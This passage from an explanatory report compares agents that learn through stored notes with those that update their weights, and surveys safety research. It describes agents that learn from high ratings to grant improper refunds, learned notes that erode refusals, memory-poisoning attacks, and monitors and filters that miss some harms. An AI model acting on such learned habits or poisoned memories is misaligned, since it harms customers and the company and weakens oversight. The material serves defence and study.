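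Wang and colleagues think the method mainly preserves abilities the model already has. On ALFWorld, it helped little when a model was too weak to do the tasks or already steady enough to finish them. The system also discards the adapter after each task, so the next task gains nothing from it, and by the definition used so far this is not on-the-job learning. The results do show that training a model on text can sometimes help more than putting the same text in the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 49.3% of the time with the progress summaries in its prompt and 54.3% when the researchers trained it on them.

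### Training a model to use its notes

A company can also leave its facts in notes and train the model to use them. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), a vendor's account of its own method, tests this on documents and data from a simulated law firm, a simulated office-supplies business and Engram's own workspace. A separate agent wrote the notes. Engram then used GRPO to train an adapter for the agent that read them, while the notes, instructions and tools stayed fixed. The reward was higher for accurate answers and lower for costly ones.

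Training raised accuracy on new questions by 7 to 20 percentage points over the same agent without training, which used the same notes and an optimized prompt. Engram says the trained agents learned which notes to read and when to check the original documents. An agent trained once still beat the untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, which suggests that it had not simply memorised them.

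Engram reports that training cost 5 to 30% as much as building the notes and paid for itself within days, because the trained models were cheaper per question than similarly accurate frontier models. How quickly training pays for itself depends on the number of questions. If training costs \$2,000 and saves 4 cents a request, it pays for itself after 50,000 requests, which takes five months at 10,000 requests a month. The results come from a company with an interest in the method, and the new questions were about the same collections as the training questions.

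### How notes and weights compare

| | Notes, with frozen weights | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | The next request can use a new note | An update may take seconds, but needs examples first |
| Cost | Extra text to read on each request | Training and testing, then little or no extra text |
| Inspection | A person can read each note | A person can only test the behaviour |
| Undoing an error | Edit or delete one note | Restore an earlier version or train again |
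| Separation of users | A folder for each user | An adapter for each user |
| Forgetting | The search misses a note, or a rewrite spoils it | New training weakens older abilities |
| Transfer to new tasks | Good when tasks share facts | Possible when tasks share a habit or skill |

Teams no longer have to update a model's weights on a quarterly schedule. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says it produces a new version of its coding model every five hours from interactions with users. In the CLaaS experiment, each training step took 5 to 10 seconds. Training ran alongside the agent's work but occupied a second graphics processor. A note is still a faster way to teach the agent the new return window, because training would need dozens of graded returns to change the agent's behaviour.

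Errors are harder to find and remove in weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) says that a user's birthday, for example, is hard to locate in a model's weights, and that most deployed agents use stores people can inspect. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that weight updates leave no record of which experience caused a change. An adapter helps somewhat because engineers can replace the whole file. But if one bad example from 3 May affected the retailer's adapter, returning to the 2 May version would also discard everything the agent had learned since.

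Giving each user separate weights can be expensive. Patel estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast that a large model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 responses at once, and that one person with a private copy could use computing power a hundred times less efficiently. Adapters share a base model, which avoids much of this expense. Wang and colleagues ran 16 tasks at once, each with its own adapter, and the whole set took 1.9 times as long as it did without training. But Transformer reports that adapters are better suited to small changes than to large new skills.

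Keeping the original weights frozen doesn't fully prevent forgetting either. *Cortex* (2026), which studies how to move information from context into weights, found that freezing the parameters that held an earlier edit did not preserve it, because those parameters work together with others that later updates change. Training on old questions again helped considerably, but the company then has to keep old examples and decide which are still correct.

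### Which changes belong in the weights

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends updating the weights with knowledge and skills that are stable, frequently used and well tested. The retailer's return window isn't stable enough to qualify. The habit of checking the purchase date before every refund meets all three conditions once tests confirm that it prevents errors.

Before training, the retailer should rule out a retrieval problem by placing the note directly in the agent's context, as in the test described earlier. If the note is clear and the agent still fails on some attempts, training can reinforce the successful ones, provided the retailer has access to the weights, many examples and a reliable way to grade the attempts. If every attempt fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so the retailer would need corrections to train on or a stronger model.

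Many companies may do best by combining in-context learning with weight updates. *Position* (2026) argues for agents that learn in context from day to day and update their weights only occasionally. Using context during training may also reduce forgetting. Chan sets out to test this hypothesis in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*. The idea is that training can change the relevant weights more selectively when the model can tell from its context which task it is doing.

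A system that combines stored notes with weight updates needs a rule for when the two conflict, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists as an open problem. If the retailer had trained its model in March on thousands of returns with a 60-day window, the model might keep approving returns under that window in June, despite a note giving the new limit of 30 days. The retailer could reduce this risk by training on simulated returns with windows of 14, 30, 60 or 90 days and rewarding the agent only when it follows the policy page it is given.

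## How to keep learned notes from doing harm

The agent that serves the retailer's customers in September differs from the one the retailer tested in January, whether its lessons go into notes or weights. A mistake in one reply harms one customer, but a bad note can affect every later request for which the agent retrieves it. Even if the agent writes a harmful note after only one request in 10,000, the chance that its store contains at least one after 10,000 requests is $1 - 0.9999^{10000}$, or 63%.

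Some of these notes will be innocent errors or outdated rules, which the maintenance described earlier can fix. But honest feedback can also teach the agent a bad habit, an outsider can plant false information in the store, and a note about one customer can turn up in another's conversation.

### When good ratings teach bad habits

Suppose customers rate each conversation, and anyone who gets a refund gives five stars, even when the policy didn't allow the refund. The agent correctly notes that refunds earn high ratings, and starts offering them to people who only wanted a different size. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Your Agent May Misevolve* to introduce "misevolution", their term for learning that changes an agent in harmful ways nobody intended.

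In one simulation, a service agent worked for 100 rounds and was given ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. The logs record that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The simulation was small and used only one model, but it suggests that a single rewarded mistake can be enough to make an agent unsafe.

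Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. On average, seven leading models followed the history and acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases, but they never acted against those interests without the history. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the figure measures how easily a model follows a bad precedent, not how often one arises in use.

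Agents can also become less careful without any ratings. A coding agent in the same study summarised what it had learned from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With those summaries in its context, it refused 54.4% of harmful programming requests, down from 99.4%.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why learned notes can make agents less safe. They let seven models learn only from harmless tasks, then tested them on three sets of harmful ones. Every model was less safe on every set with its notes than without them. To rule out prompt length as the cause, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser tasks before learning, 51% with its notes and 38% with the extra instructions. The notes probably did harm because they described how to finish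 a task but hardly ever when to refuse one. Retrieving more notes made the agent less safe, even though each was harmless by itself.

Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a system that keeps only the notes that improve success may discard the cautious ones. For example, the retailer's agent could lose a note to confirm a customer's identity before changing bank details, because the check adds a step and rarely improves a rating.

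Better performance can hide this kind of damage. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks involving a fictional person's email, calendar, finances and other records, and compared learning agents with copies that did not learn. The learning agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, while the copies completed 35.7%. But the learning agents broke a safety requirement in 43.9% of those tasks, while the copies did so in none of them.

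Those rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers had searched for tasks on which only the learning agent would fail. Over all the tasks tried during the search, the learning agents failed 32% of the time and the copies 24%. Even that gap may be too large, since the search kept revising tasks to make only the learning agent fail. Among the selected tasks, learned tools and skills led to failures more often (55.8%) than learned instructions (38.8%) or memory (37.1%). One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

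### Hostile content in the store

An agent that carries out a harmful request may save the method as a skill and later use it for someone who asked for nothing harmful. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests. Every agent used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so other models may behave differently.

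In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or harmful text into the agent's memory, and the agent later treats it as its own knowledge. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) cites two earlier attacks that succeeded 76.8% and at least 80% of the time. It also reports that OWASP, a software security non-profit, now lists memory poisoning as a risk.

A planted note can do harm without looking like an attack. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added ordinary sentences containing wrong facts to an agent's memory. Although these made up only 1.2% of the store, accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 85% to 30%. The memory system's filter had caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it blocked none of the 360 false statements. A false sentence about a customer's order reads like a true one, so a filter would have to know the facts to tell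 them apart. Karunanidhi works for the company that makes the memory system, but the result is unlikely to be exaggerated in the company's favour, since it shows the system failing. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also found that defences against hidden instructions miss plausible false entries, though it tested only one model.

Defences based on where a note came from have done better. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) presents a system in which each note keeps the authority of its original source. For example, a customer's claim carries only the customer's authority, even after the agent has summarised it. Before the agent acts, a fixed rule checks whether that source may authorise the action. Across eight models, no attack succeeded and the agent could still do all its legitimate work. When attackers disguised a note's origin, 68% of attacks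 got past a defence that scored how trustworthy the content looked, and 47% got past one that traced each note's history.

*Forget to Improve* (2026) reports a similar result for a check on notes entering the store. The check reduced attack success from about 80% to zero and still admitted useful notes from other agents. But it relies partly on whether a note reads like an instruction, so it might miss plain false statements like Karunanidhi's. In both studies, the zero applies only to the attacks the researchers tried.

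### One customer's details in another's conversation

A shared store can also leak information without any attacker. Suppose the agent writes in its general notes that Ms Ortega's card was stolen and her refunds should go to a new account. The next customer named Ortega may learn about the theft, or have a refund sent to the wrong person. Preferences can also leak, and this is harder to notice. If one customer asks for one-line answers and the agent writes that "customers prefer one-line answers", every customer will get them.

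Syed and colleagues list a case in which an agent recalls an earlier user's health data in a new session. They rate it as critical in their own judgement, but they don't measure how often such leaks happen. Das and colleagues tested a related problem, in which an agent reveals more of one person's information than a task or its recipient requires. The learning agents failed 40.6% of the privacy tests. Those tests came from the same search for failures and involved only one user's records, so the rate doesn't apply to a store that many customers share.

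### Who may write, and where

The retailer should decide who can write to the agent's memory store before the agent saves its first note. On Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's platform for running agents, a developer can attach up to eight memory stores to a session, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. Each store is a collection of text documents that the agent can read and write to unless the developer makes the store read-only. The file system enforces that setting, so the agent can't write there even if a message persuades it to try.

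Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests a read-only memory store for the whole organisation and a writable one for each user. The retailer could set up its memory stores as follows.

| Store | What it holds | Agent's access during a conversation | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Return windows and refund limits | Read only | Staff responsible for the policy |
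| Shared lessons | Approved notes and skills, such as the one for bundled returns | Read only | A reviewer |
| One customer's store | That customer's preferences and past problems | Read and write | The agent |

The agent could write proposed lessons in the customer's own store, and a separate program could copy them to a review list after removing names and order numbers. A proposal store shared by all customers would be riskier, because the platform's documentation describes no write-only access. Any session that could add a proposal could also read other customers' proposals.

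These permissions slow learning, because a lesson from one conversation can't help the next customer until someone approves it. They also don't prevent bad notes within a customer's own store. If a customer insists that a supervisor promised a 90-day return window, the agent may save the claim and treat it as true a month later. The permissions won't prevent a leak if the retailer's software attaches the wrong customer's store, and a mistake in the read-only store can reach everyone.

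### A source for every entry

The change log in Managed Agents records the session in which the agent wrote a note, but not whether a claim in the note came from the customer, a web page or the policy. The retailer's harness should therefore label each claim with its source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly bases a note's authority on the platform's own records, because a summary may omit or misstate where its claims came from.

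Using these labels to rank notes can shut out useful information. Karunanidhi's system gives each note a score that combines its similarity to the question, $s$, with the trust placed in its source, $t$:

$$\text{score} = a\,s + b\,t.$$

An untrusted note can outrank a trusted one only if its similarity is higher by more than $b\,\Delta t/a$, where $\Delta t$ is the difference between their sources' trust scores. At the system's original settings this margin was 0.175, but the false notes had gained 0.32 in similarity, and the ranking gave no measurable protection.

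Raising $b$ increased the margin to about 0.54. In a test where most untrusted notes were harmless, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded all of them and accuracy fell to 4%. The retailer's agent learns about a broken kettle mainly from the customer, whose claims it can't fully trust. It should be able to read those claims without treating them as permission to pay a refund.

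A model that judges each note can withhold notes without good reason and use more tokens, even when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations. A filter that judged notes as the agent retrieved them withheld at least one note on 14.9% of questions, and an audit found good reason for only two of 50 sampled removals. The filter increased token use by 3%, and all four defences together increased it by 4.5%. None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, but the study could have missed a loss of two or three points.

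Source labels also can't catch an honest lesson that rewards the wrong thing. The note about refunds and ratings would have an impeccable source.

### Review, history and rollback

A person should read each proposed note before it enters the shared store. With a weekly review, a useful note waits three and a half days on average. The agent would handle about 23 bundled returns in that time, at 200 a month. If the note raises success from 30% to 90%, the delay causes about 14 avoidable failures, which cost \$84 in staff time at \$6 each.

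Rejecting good notes can do more harm than delaying them. In the trading tasks of *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, agents produced candidate updates that would have substantially improved performance on unseen tasks, but the updates they selected consistently fell short of that improvement. The main bottleneck was judging the candidates, so better checks might recover some of the missed improvement.

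Mao and colleagues built an automatic reviewer that could delete or narrow unsafe parts of a skill but not add text. They also added a check that ran whenever the agent retrieved a skill. In new sessions, harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. A second version tested each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it. It reduced harm by 16.0 percentage points while keeping the success rate within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

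A reviewer who reads notes one at a time will miss harm that comes from many of them together, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Reviewing the whole store now and then helps catch it. Dreaming, Anthropic's review between tasks, leaves the original store intact, so the retailer can compare the old and new stores before switching to the new one.

If a bad note gets through, the version history can help undo it. Each entry in Anthropic's *Memory Versions* records who made the change. The platform has no single command for restoring an old version, so a developer has to retrieve the earlier text and write it back. Older versions may disappear after 30 days, though the platform keeps the recent versions of notes still in use. The retailer should export its history regularly, since it may not notice a bad refund rule until the quarter's accounts are ready.

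Deleting a note doesn't delete its earlier versions. If a customer asks the retailer to remove personal details, a developer also has to redact them from those versions. Redaction removes the text but keeps the record of who changed the note and when.

Restoring last month's store would remove the bad note along with every good one written since, so undoing individual notes is better where possible. But the agent may already have used the bad note to write others. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) discusses research on recording which notes depend on which, so that a developer can correct only the affected ones. Rollback also can't recover refunds the agent has already paid, and it can't begin until someone notices the problem.

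### Safety tests and hard limits

The retailer should keep a fixed set of safety tests and rerun it whenever the shared store of notes changes. One test might ask for a refund after the return window has closed, and another might ask for a different customer's address. Running each test with and without the notes, as with the reset baseline, helps show whether the notes caused a failure. The agent shouldn't write notes during these tests, or it may learn the tests. The set should also include harmless requests, because an agent that has stored too many refusals may turn good customers away.

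With 300 tests at \$0.50 each, running both versions costs \$300. The retailer would probably approve notes in batches to limit this expense, which delays some lessons further. The tests can also miss a harmful note that the agent rarely retrieves. If the agent retrieves the note for one request in 1,000, a representative set of 300 requests has only a 26% chance of including such a request. The retailer should therefore also run a few tests on the subject of each new note.

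Some rules are too important to leave to the agent's judgement of its notes. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves, unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. This single instruction was useful, but the agents still made unsafe choices in about half the cases.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger measures on memories that already contained misleading notes. By the third round of questions, those notes misled Qwen3-235B 76.9% of the time. Safety instructions reduced this to 45.4%, and adding a tool for correcting memories reduced it to 16.7%. When simulated users praised risky answers, the rate with the correction tool was 26.9%. The defences helped much less on tasks that involved using other tools, where the third-round failure rate was 83.1% with no defences, 84.3% with safety instructions alone and 70.0% with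 both.

The retailer can enforce firmer limits in the software that pays refunds. The refund tool could check the purchase date against the current policy and require a person's approval for refunds above \$50, regardless of what the agent has written in its notes. The agent then can't learn a reasonable exception, such as accepting a late return after a delivery delay, until staff change the rule.

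These limits also allow harm below the threshold. If the agent learns to give unnecessary \$40 refunds on 2% of 10,000 monthly requests, the retailer loses \$8,000 a month, though no payment reaches \$50. A limit on total refunds would reveal the pattern, but it might also stop legitimate refunds during a busy week.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can catch some of what these limits miss. Das and colleagues tested one that stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. At that rate, it would flag about 970 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests even if all were harmless. The monitor caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from learned instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those from tools and skills. A harmful step inside a stored tool may never appear in the agent's reasoning, so the retailer also has to check what the tool does.
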